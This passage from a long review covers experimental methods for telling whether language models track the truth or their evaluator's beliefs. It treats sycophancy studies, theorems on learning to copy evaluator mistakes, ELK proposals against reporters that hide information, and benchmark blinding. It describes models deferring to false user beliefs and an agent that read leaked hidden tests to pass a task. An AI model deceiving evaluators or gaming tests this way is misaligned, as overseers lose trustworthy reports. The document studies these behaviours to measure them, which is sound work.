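| No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are | Some cigarettes are not addictive | Yes | No | 46% |
| No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes | 92% |
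| No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are | Some cigarettes are not addictive | No | No | 8% |

By the same formulas, the effect of validity is 0.19 and the effect of believability is 0.65. The figure for validity is an average of two different effects. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable and a difference of 0.38 when it was not.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a similar test of 14 language models, giving separate accuracies for arguments where logic and intuition agree and arguments where they conflict. If valid and invalid arguments are equally common in both groups, the first accuracy minus the second equals the effect of believability, and their sum minus 1 equals the effect of validity. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was right on 82% of the arguments where logic and intuition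 agree and 35% of those where they conflict, which gives 0.47 for believability and 0.17 for validity. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99% and 98%, so believability hardly affected it. The average gap between the two accuracies across the 14 models was 11 points.

These gaps are not evidence that the model tracks its evaluator, however, because its own knowledge of the world can produce the same errors. A conclusion that most evaluators would find believable is usually one that the model has reason to believe too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the claim fixed and change who the model expects to judge it.

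### A baseline without the evaluator's view

Comparing an evaluator who believes a claim with one who disbelieves it shows the size of the evaluator effect, but not what the model would have answered without knowing the evaluator's view. Experimenters therefore add a baseline that leaves the view out.

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, built one by deleting the user's stated belief from each of 8,234 two-option questions and keeping the rest. They count agreement as sycophantic only if stating the belief caused it. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With $s$ as the logit of the option that agrees with the user minus the logit of the other option, the effect of the belief on one question is

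$$\Delta = s(\text{belief stated}) - s(\text{belief removed}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ is a shift towards the user, even if it is too small to change the answer. Hassani and colleagues also put the agreeing option first in half the questions and second in the rest. Otherwise, a model that favoured the first option could appear to favour the user.

A baseline and one false belief are still not enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions with no stated belief, with "yes" as the user's belief and with "no" as the user's belief. Two of their results show why the third condition matters:

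| Share of correct answers | No belief | Correct belief | Incorrect belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning before it answers | 61.3% | 71.0% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answering directly | 51.5% | 48.1% | 47.4% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen gained points when the user's stated belief was correct and lost points when it was incorrect, as a model that follows the user would. DeepSeek lost points in both cases, including 3.4 when the user was right, so nearly all of its loss came from the presence of a stated belief, whatever the belief was. Testing only incorrect beliefs would have made both models look sycophantic, with losses of 5.2 and 4.1 points.

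The models could also answer "Uncertain", and most of DeepSeek's net loss under incorrect beliefs came from shifts to that answer. This option lets a model stop affirming a true claim without denying it, so $1-A$ is no longer the rate of denial. The experimenter therefore has to record affirmations and denials separately.

### Screening for what the model knows

A model may answer a conflict trial incorrectly because it doesn't know the answer, so researchers first screen for questions it can answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in a neutral prompt, then adds an endorsement of a wrong option and measures how often the model chooses that option.

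*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a stricter comparison using science and mathematics questions. Researchers recorded the model's answer to each question alone, then asked it again with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Each pair shared the same question and biography and differed only in the user's answer and the model's response. This produces clean examples of switching, but the researchers choose the share of switches in the set, so that share can't be used to estimate how often the model switches.

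One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers in a four-option test and guesses the rest. It passes the screen on the 60% it knows and on a quarter of the other 40%, so one in seven of the questions that pass are lucky guesses. If the experimenter reorders the options and asks again, most of the lucky guesses will turn into errors even without an evaluator. Asking several times before the main test, with new wording and a new order of options, removes most of these questions.

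A strict screen also limits the result to questions the model is certain about. A model may hold to the truth on those questions but defer to the evaluator when it is only fairly sure. Reporting the effects at several levels of baseline accuracy is therefore better than choosing one cut-off.

### What an average can hide

The invented model would produce exactly its four rates of 0.96, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.04 if it followed the truth on 31% of questions, followed the evaluator on 61% and picked one of the two answers at random on the remaining 8%. But the same rates could come from a model that combined both influences on every question and gave the true answer to each conflict question about a third of the time. Repeating each question would distinguish the two, because the first model would give the same answer every time on most questions, while the second model's answers to conflict questions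 would vary.

If the 31% were all arithmetic and the 61% were all medicine, the overall truth effect would greatly understate the effect in one subject and greatly overstate it in the other. A model that agreed with users on half of the topics and contradicted them equally often on the others would have an evaluator effect of zero, because the two tendencies would cancel out.

The Chinese-language experiment contains a real case of opposite changes. When the models answered directly and the user stated an incorrect belief, overall accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 4.1 points. Liu and colleagues then separated the questions by their true answer:

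| Change in accuracy, in points | Qwen | DeepSeek | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer "yes", user said "no" | −4.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| True answer "no", user said "yes" | +4.5 | +7.1 | +9.9 |

The second row means that the models answered "no" more often after the user had said "yes", which deference can't explain. Either kind of remark from the user seems to have made these models more likely to say "no", and the overall figures don't show this.

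Random variation can also look like an effect. When Liu and colleagues generated ten rounds of answers to 100 of the questions, between 5% and 7% of initially correct answers became incorrect after a false belief, depending on the model and setting. The standard deviation between rounds was 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, so the result of a single round that size could be very misleading.

Even the truth effect can change when a model's ability to recognize the truth does not. Trippas and colleagues use signal detection theory, in which a person accepts an argument when its apparent strength exceeds a threshold. In their example, two people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well, but one has a stricter threshold. The strict person accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the lenient person accepts 84% and 50%. The difference is 24 points for one and 34 for the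 other. Signal detection theory corrects for this by converting both rates to positions on a normal curve before subtracting:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{rate for valid}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{rate for invalid})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Both people have a $d'$ of 1. Averaging their rates first gives 57% and 28%, and a $d'$ of only 0.76, which is true of neither. Trippas and colleagues avoided this by modelling individual people and arguments in 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability generally made people readier to accept an argument and did not generally reduce their ability to tell valid from invalid, contrary to what decades of work with raw differences had concluded.

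Similarly, expecting an evaluator's approval might make a language model readier to affirm any claim, or it might make the model less sensitive to the truth. The raw truth effect can't always distinguish these, so it is worth calculating $d'$ separately for claims the evaluator would believe and claims the evaluator would disbelieve. In the invented model, $d'$ is about 1.4 for both.

### Changing what the model expects

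Changing the evaluator's actual opinion does not vary $E$ if the model's prediction of that opinion stays the same. The study of dog handlers by DeChant and colleagues had a similar weakness, because handlers given different instructions reported the same expectation of finding a target.

The resulting error makes the model look more truthful than it is. Suppose a model chooses its answers only to match the evaluator's judgment, and a prompt says that the evaluator holds a mistaken view. In half of these trials, the model answers in line with that view. In the other half, it predicts that the evaluator will notice the mistake and reward the correct answer. Its truth effect and evaluator effect will both be 0.5, so it will look half truthful even though it doesn't track the truth at all.

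Researchers can partly check whether the manipulation worked by asking the model, in a separate conversation with the same background information, which answer the evaluator would accept. If its predictions differ between the conditions, the manipulation probably worked. But these predictions may not match the ones that influence its answers in the main test, so the check detects a failed manipulation more reliably than it confirms a successful one.

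The change should also affect nothing else that bears on the answer. A user's stated opinion can be both evidence about the claim and a sign of what the user will approve. As one remedy, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* proposes varying whether the user can see the model's reply, which changes the audience but not the evidence.

### What follows if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

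The two-by-two design measures a model after training. Friedl and colleagues use two theorems about an idealized learner to address the separate question of whether training could have guaranteed a model that tracks the truth.

An agent is *robustly capable* if it adopts the policy with the highest possible reward whenever conditions in its environment change. For example, suppose a system answers questions about the weather from one station's reports, and its answers are scored against another station's observations. If the first station's wind gauge jams at zero, a robustly capable system that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately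 correct causal model of its environment. When that environment includes an evaluator, the agent models how the evaluator reaches its verdicts as well as the facts.

Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe when it answers, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

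An answer earns the reward of 1 only if it matches the evaluator's verdict, so its average reward is the probability that the evaluator will choose it. Suppose the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the code has a bug, but the bug would be subtle, so it thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer will pass the code. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average, and "incorrect" earns 0.2. If the model maximizes reward, it answers "correct" even though it thinks the code probably has a bug.

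When mistakes are random, the same calculation favours the honest answer. If the engineer understands the code but records the wrong label on a random 10% of snippets, the probability of the label "incorrect" is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Removing predictable errors from training data therefore helps more than removing the same number of random ones.

Greater capability makes the problem in Theorem 5.1 worse. A weak model may not learn which bugs the engineer misses, and so do best by reporting its own view. A stronger model trained on the same labels can learn this and do better by copying the engineer's mistakes. But the theorem does not imply that the agent is often dishonest. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as honest only if all of its answers are, so a predictable evaluator mistake on one kind of question is enough to disqualify it.

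### What follows if the evaluator makes none in training

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training and wrong in some situation outside it. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that is most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. In training, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal expertly in every situation therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training method that is *indifferent* between equally capable agents may produce it. This agent gives the evaluator's answer in the situation where the evaluator is wrong.

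By the same argument, training may also produce an honest agent. The theorem does not cover training methods that favour one of the two agents, such as by inspecting internal activations. An algorithm could also have an unidentified tendency towards honest reporting. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what developers know, and developers could not rely on a tendency they did not know about.

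Conflict trials can still distinguish the two agents after training. But if developers then add those trials to training, they face the original problem again, because the agent may match the improved evaluator and fail where that evaluator is wrong.

Real models also don't meet the assumptions. None is optimal under every change in its environment. Theorem 5.1 requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, which is untrue of a chatbot whose user acts on its advice. Both theorems also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to each.

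Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, reach a stronger conclusion from a related argument. They imagine a question about a study by a Dr. Yamamoto, who exists in only one of two possible worlds. A supervisor who lacks the resources to check gives a plausible answer the same reward in both. Mason and Anand infer that the model must learn to behave identically in the two worlds, even if it has retrieved different documents in each.

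That inference goes too far. Because the rewards are equal, training on these two cases does not lead the model to treat them differently, but the model may have learned to do so from other questions that the supervisor could check. According to Theorem 5.2, training on verifiable questions may generalize as honesty, but the rewards do not guarantee it.

### Two worlds that look the same

Some entrants in the 2022 ELK contest tried to build the comparison into training. They started from the pair of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. For the claim "the diamond is on the pedestal", the pair keeps $E$ at 1 and changes $T$, so it isolates $A(1,1)-A(0,1)$. This difference is 1 for the direct translator and 0 for the human simulator.

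In training, nobody knows which world is which, so the entrants proposed rewarding something they could measure anyway. A reporter might get more reward if its answers were hard to predict, or if they changed when the predictor's internal state changed. The four rates show why the Alignment Research Center's reply about random numbers is a strong one. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond was 90% likely to be safe. A reporter that samples from this person's beliefs would report the diamond missing 10% of the time. Its answers would vary, but it would affirm the claim at a rate of 0.9 in both worlds, so the difference would still be zero.

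When human simulation is much simpler than direct translation, simulation with random choices is also simpler than direct translation, and training could still select it. The Center had already published this counterexample, so it gave the best of these proposals honourable mentions of $1,000 rather than prizes.

Other entrants tried to reward only informative variation by having a second AI use the reporter's answers for a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help it much. The Center replied that the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Proposals that addressed hiding information in word choice won prizes, but the second problem remained open.

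Another prize-winning proposal changed $E$ and kept $T$ fixed. A thief steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen goes up faster in each attempt, until in the tenth it rises entirely between two camera frames. The diamond is gone every time, but a person watching the footage would notice the first nine thefts and miss the tenth. The human simulator's answer changes from "gone" to "safe" at the tenth attempt, while the translator's stays the same. The proposal would penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

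Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. The proposal used the distance between the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a fact while barely changing the state. The proposal would then penalize the translator for reporting the change correctly.

Both comparisons work better as tests than as training rewards, because an experimenter who stages the theft knows where the diamond is and doesn't need to infer it from the reporter's behaviour. Staging requires an environment whose facts the experimenter controls, such as a simulation. The Center's objection to training in simulations also applies to testing in them, because a reporter that translates directly in a simulated vault might not do so in a real one.

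## Blinding: keeping the evaluator's belief out of the model's reach

Pfungst could blind Hans with a piece of leather because the horse picked up the cue by sight alone. In a text-only test, a language model receives the question, the answer options, any earlier conversation and the files it opens as text. To blind the model, an experimenter has to make sure that none of this text reveals what the evaluator believes the answer to be.

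Blinding a model is in one way easier than blinding an animal, because the experimenter can read every word the model receives and can run the same model on the same item with and without a suspected cue. But somebody who knew the answer usually wrote the question, and their wording can hint at it. The experimenter can delete some cues, such as a user's stated opinion. Others, such as the order of the options, can't be deleted, so the experimenter varies them until they no longer predict the answer.

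### Leading wording

A single word can change a model's answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Neither option was correct, so any shift in agreement came from the wording. On average, models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised agreement by 24 points over the plain question.

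The obvious remedy is to ask the plain question, but plain questions differ too:

| Plain question | Models agree | Change when the user adds "right?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7 points |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | −1 point |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often when the user added "right?", by 19, 2 or 51 percentage points depending on how the plain question was worded. The 2-point drop is small because the model agreed with only 2% of the plain questions in that wording, so its agreement could hardly fall further. An experimenter who used only one wording as the neutral baseline would therefore have measured an effect that depended partly on that choice.

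Mirror-image prompts are a better countermeasure. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, which cancels a model's preference for one of them and any constant tendency to say yes. *SWAY* (2026) adds a sentence asserting one answer or its opposite, at three levels of confidence. On a factual test, the experimenter can check whether a wording is neutral by asking whether a claim is true and, separately, whether it is false. If the model says yes to both, it is responding to the wording.

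### The order and length of the options

If question writers tend to put the right answer in the same place, a model can find it from its position alone. Models also favour certain positions or letters. According to the review of earlier work in *GYROval* (2026), this preference persists when a model is told that the order is random and when it reasons before answering. The usual remedy is to rotate the options so that each one appears once in every position. With four options, this takes four runs per question, compared with 24 to test every possible order.

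Rotation does not catch every answer that depends on order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined questions whose answers stayed the same through all four rotations and found that about one in ten of those answers changed under another set of four orders, so it is worth holding some orders back as a check.

Length can be a much stronger cue. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that made-up answers in the HaluEval QA benchmark averaged 11.2 words, while accurate ones averaged 2.3. A program would do very well by picking the shorter answer, without any knowledge of the subject. Researchers can remove this cue by matching lengths within each pair, and can check for it by trying to predict from length alone which answer is accurate. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, matching lengths would not be enough, because other features of style also separate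 accurate answers from made-up ones.

### Guessing the answer without the question

Style is hard to judge by eye, so researchers train simple programs to look for it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from simple features of the prompts, such as counts of words and of adjacent word pairs. Their programs could not reason about law, causes or space. Pacchiardi and colleagues scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance:

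$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers a program predicted correctly, and $c$ is the share that guessing would get right. With two equally common answers, an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2. Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two.

These programs still saw the words of the question. Namjoo and colleagues hid it completely. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, in a version that pairs one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. They described each answer by six features:

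- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are
- how varied its vocabulary is

A simple classifier, trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful cue was negation, which opens a quarter of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. Without counts of negations, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62.5%.

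A score in the high sixties on this benchmark need not reflect any knowledge of the world, but that doesn't show whether a particular model uses the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a misleading pattern in the data a spurious correlation, and reserves "shortcut" for a model's use of one. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier learned the link between negation and truth from the benchmark's own labels, which a model being tested may never have seen. Negation is also partly a legitimate cue, since the right reply to a question based on a misconception is often "No".

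A leak cannot explain every high score. Suppose a cue points to the right answer on 70 of 100 questions, and a model answers 95 correctly. Even if all 5 errors fall among the 30 questions where the cue points to a wrong answer, the model gets 25 of those 30 right, or 83%. It must be using something besides that cue, though this could be another cue.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared scores on questions their programs had predicted correctly with scores on the rest, looking for signs that models used the cues. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable questions. The researchers call this evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions might simply be easier.

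Reversing the cue is more informative, as it was when Pfungst stayed bent past the right number. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and contained negation and hedging, while the true answer was a bare assertion. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong. The researchers also trained nine probes on TruthfulQA, each using the internal representations of a different language model. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B was right on 63% of ordinary new pairs and 27% of the reversed ones, so it had learned to rely a good deal on style. This shows a risk of training probes on such data, but not how Llama itself would answer.

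Namjoo and colleagues cleaned the benchmark by removing the pairs that most reinforced the pattern. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%. That figure offers limited reassurance, because they used the same six features to choose which pairs to remove and to measure the result. After retraining on the cleaned pairs, the Llama probe's accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45%, still no better than guessing. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low score "does not certify the subset as free of leakage".

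Results from hiding the question are harder to interpret with a capable model than with a simple classifier, because the model may know which option is true or work out what the question was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly, well above chance. Some of the written reasoning relied on shallow cues. For a question about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and one model chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy stopped working.

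Other models tried to reconstruct the question. On the science questions, their reconstructions matched the original in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Success without the question can therefore involve real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) tests for this in its audit by asking the model to guess both the missing question and the answer. A right answer is more suspicious when the model guesses the question wrong.

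### Earlier turns and stored profiles

Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later prompts, so a prompt may reveal the user's opinion even when the question doesn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages designed to draw agreement that the facts did not warrant. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 points. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

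In two controls, a profile of somebody else made little difference and a long conversation about unrelated science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so neither the presence of a profile nor the length of the prompt explains the increase. But earlier conversation with a different fictional user also raised the rate slightly, so deleting only the current user's opinions may leave some of the influence in place.

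Profiles matter less once the user has stated a view, because the prompt already contains the belief. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalized and generic prompts on factual questions. In both conditions, the user stated a wrong answer. Eight of nine models showed no significant difference in how often they agreed with the user, and the ninth agreed less often when the prompt was personalized.

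Stored memories can be worse than the conversation they came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a related question later. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the answer the misconception favoured. For GPT-5.2:

| What the model received before the question | Switched, moral questions | Switched, science questions |
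|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories extracted by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Memories extracted by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories extracted by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The memory systems tended to keep the user's claim and lose the context that corrected it. With Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticized the misconception. When the user had been right, the stored belief corrected between 72% and 87% of the moral answers that the models had initially gotten wrong. A leak of this kind can therefore raise a test score as well as lower it, and the higher score would be mistaken for the model's own knowledge.

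The experimenter can keep earlier conversations from revealing the evaluator's belief by starting a fresh session for every question, with memory and profiles switched off. If some context has to stay, the experimenter can give the same context to a separate copy of the model and ask it to guess the user's view. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and had them rate how well two models inferred their politics. The models' political explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the inference was accurate. So if the copy guesses no better with the context than without it, that is a reasonable sign that the blinding worked, though a model might use a hint that it fails to report.

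### Files in the test environment

A model working as an agent can search its computer, which may contain the evaluator's answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug in Ansible, a program for managing computers. The corrected code and the hidden tests were in its workspace. The agent read them, submitted the official fix and confirmed that its files matched the official ones byte for byte.

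*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious leak in SWE-Bench-Pro, the programming benchmark from which that task came. Its public test environments included the project's later change history, which inflated the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. Experimenters can prevent both leaks by deleting the later history and running the hidden tests on a separate machine. Running the same tasks before and after these fixes shows how much the leaked files had contributed to the scores.

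Searching for leftover answers also helps, if someone reads the results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scanned everything its agents could see during seven tasks and got 348 hits, none of which was a real leak. Some hits, for instance, came from agents using the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented.

The task description can also contain hints, and removing them all can change which problems the test covers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of a benchmark's bug reports named a file that the correct repair changes. So did 28.6% of matched control reports, which suggests that people who report bugs often name the file. Excluding every pair in which either report did so removed 98 of 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports were about half as long as the excluded ones, so the blinded test removed this hint but no longer covered the same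 kind of problem.

### Blinding the scorer

Hiding the expected answer from the model does little good if the scorer knows which result to expect. When the scorer is another language model, a label saying who produced the answer can change the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list and then rate one another's choices. Choices labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled "another language model". Who had actually chosen them made no significant difference. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reported that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text.

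The scorer should therefore see neither the model's name nor the experimental condition. *SGHA* (2026) describes a sound procedure, which is to finish collecting the answers, hide the labels, and use the key only after scoring. But the scorer may still be able to identify the model without its name. In Chae and colleagues' study, ten models made selections without writing any prose, and a simple classifier still matched selections to the right model 50.7% of the time. Asking the scorer to guess the source of the answers is a simple way to test whether it can identify the model too.

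Judges can still receive information about the expected result when the systems' names are hidden. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) did not tell its judges which system had produced an answer, but their prompt included the average score that people had received. This raised the judges' scores, which the experiment then compared with the same human average.

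Even a blinded judge can make errors that favour one condition. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, asked nine models to turn short database entries into sentences. Some entries were true, and others had been made false by swapping names, places or dates. Two judges then rated the same sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entry, without being told which entries were false.

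| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a false entry on the rating | −0.049 | −0.177 |
| Agreement with people on 108 held-out sentences (weighted kappa) | 0.711 | 0.350 |
| Shift in ratings when told the kind of entry | 0.050 | 0.148 |

If Kochelka and colleagues had used DeepSeek as their only judge, they could have reported that models garble information they disbelieve. DeepSeek's ratings were within one point of the human ratings 81% of the time on the sentences used to tune its instructions, which might have seemed good enough. The problem became clear on the held-out sentences, which were rated by people who did not know which model had written a sentence or how the judge had rated it.

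Kimi was the better judge, but its errors were uneven too. It was more generous than people by 0.35 points on sentences from true entries and by 0.16 on those from false ones. This 0.19-point difference is in the same direction as the effect Kimi measured and almost four times as large. If it holds across the full set, people would have found no penalty for false entries.

Experimenters therefore need to compare a judge's errors in each condition, as well as measure its overall agreement with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples, but the remaining 8% is larger than the 7-point effect of user profiles. That effect is secure only if the grader makes the same kinds of error about equally often with and without a profile.

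### What a blinded model still knows

Clever Hans had no cues once he could not see his questioner, but a language model trained on many judgments keeps what it learned from them even when the experimenter removes every cue from the prompt.

Parikh's experiment included successive versions of four openly published models. Before the later stages of training, none of them distinguished reliably between "maybe?" and "right?". By the end, all four agreed more with the tentative user, by 10 to 28 points. The models learned to respond to tone during the later training, but the experiment doesn't show which judgments they learned it from.

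Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with automated graders whose rubrics emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasize the value gave more unwarranted agreement than its counterpart, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Even so, training with the graders changed the model's answers to later test prompts that contained no rubric.

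Such a model can pass a blinded test without tracking the truth. If it gives whatever answer a typical evaluator would believe, it doesn't need the names, opinions, profiles and stray files that the experimenter removes. It may also detect that it is being tested and infer that there is a grader, even if nobody has mentioned one. In the code review example, deleting the engineer's comments doesn't make the subtle bug any easier to notice, so a model that has learned what engineers overlook will still approve the code.

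## Setting the truth against a user's stated belief

Sycophancy experiments deliberately give the model the information about its evaluator's beliefs that blinding removes. The experimenter chooses a false belief, tells the model that the user holds it, and measures how far the model's answer moves towards it. The user is the evaluator, so every question with a false belief attached is a conflict trial.

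### The standard experiment

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask a question without giving anyone's opinion, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", with Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart as options.
2. Keep the question only if the model answers correctly.
3. Pick a wrong option that a user might plausibly believe, here Sydney.
4. Ask again in a new conversation, adding "I believe the answer is Sydney."
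5. Count how often the model answers "Sydney", and subtract how often it gives that answer when asked again without the belief.

Changing only the user's stated belief about a false claim measures part of the evaluator effect. In a common variant, the model answers first and the user then objects: "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney."

The choice of wrong option affects the result. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used the wrong option that a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated highest. A random wrong option would probably be easier to resist, so a low rate of switching may only mean that the wrong answers were implausible.

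The subtraction in step 5 keeps ordinary inconsistency from counting as deference. The experiment also needs trials in which the user is right, since any stated belief might make a model less accurate. But if the experimenter keeps only questions the model already answers correctly, a correct user can't improve its score. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore added questions the models had answered incorrectly, with the user endorsing the right answer.

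Screening also removes the questions on which a model is most easily swayed. In their test of Chinese models, Liu and colleagues tracked how individual answers changed after a user stated a false belief. When answering directly, DeepSeek replaced 12.1% of its correct answers with the user's wrong answer and 18.4% with "Uncertain". When reasoning before it answered, Qwen replaced 56.1% of its "Uncertain" answers with the user's wrong answer. A test that began only with correct answers would have missed these changes by Qwen.

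A model can agree with a user without being sycophantic. One that names Canberra as Australia's capital agrees with every user who already thought so, but it would have given the same answer to anyone else.

### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models on questions about politics, philosophy and research on language processing, adding a user's opinion to each question. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large models agreed with the user even before any training on human ratings, and that training neither increased nor removed the tendency.

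People disagree about most of those questions, so the experiment could not compare the user's opinion with a known truth. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used false sums instead. When the prompt included no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time. When the user endorsed the same sums, the models tended to accept them. Ignorance doesn't explain the change, since the models had rejected these sums without the user's opinion.

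Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, extended the tests to suggested answers, challenges such as "Are you sure?", and feedback on work that the user claimed to like or to have written. They also looked for a cause in the training data, where people had judged pairs of responses, and found that a response's match with the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. This result supports the common explanation that models learn to agree because raters reward agreement.

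### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a user's stated belief could still sway many models' answers. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite experiments in which "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across the seven model families.

Counting switched answers misses partial deference, such as a model that thinks a plan will fail but tells a hopeful user that it might work out. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured such shifts in ordinary prose. They wrote 349 claims and had two models generate about 32 prompts for each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two other judgments then turned text into numbers: how confident in the claim the user seemed ($v$), and how confident the model's reply sounded ($c$). For each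 claim, the researchers fitted

$$\operatorname{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(v),$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The score is the average $\beta$ multiplied by 100. Suppose a user's apparent confidence rises from 20% to 80% and a model's replies centre on 50%. With a score of 28, the confidence in its replies would rise from about 40% to 60%. With a score of 1, it would rise by less than one point.

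Botas and colleagues also tested instructions that take a claim for granted, such as a doctor's request for a report justifying a patient's discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". They kept only instructions for which the truth of the claim mattered. In August 2026, the scores of leading models included:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
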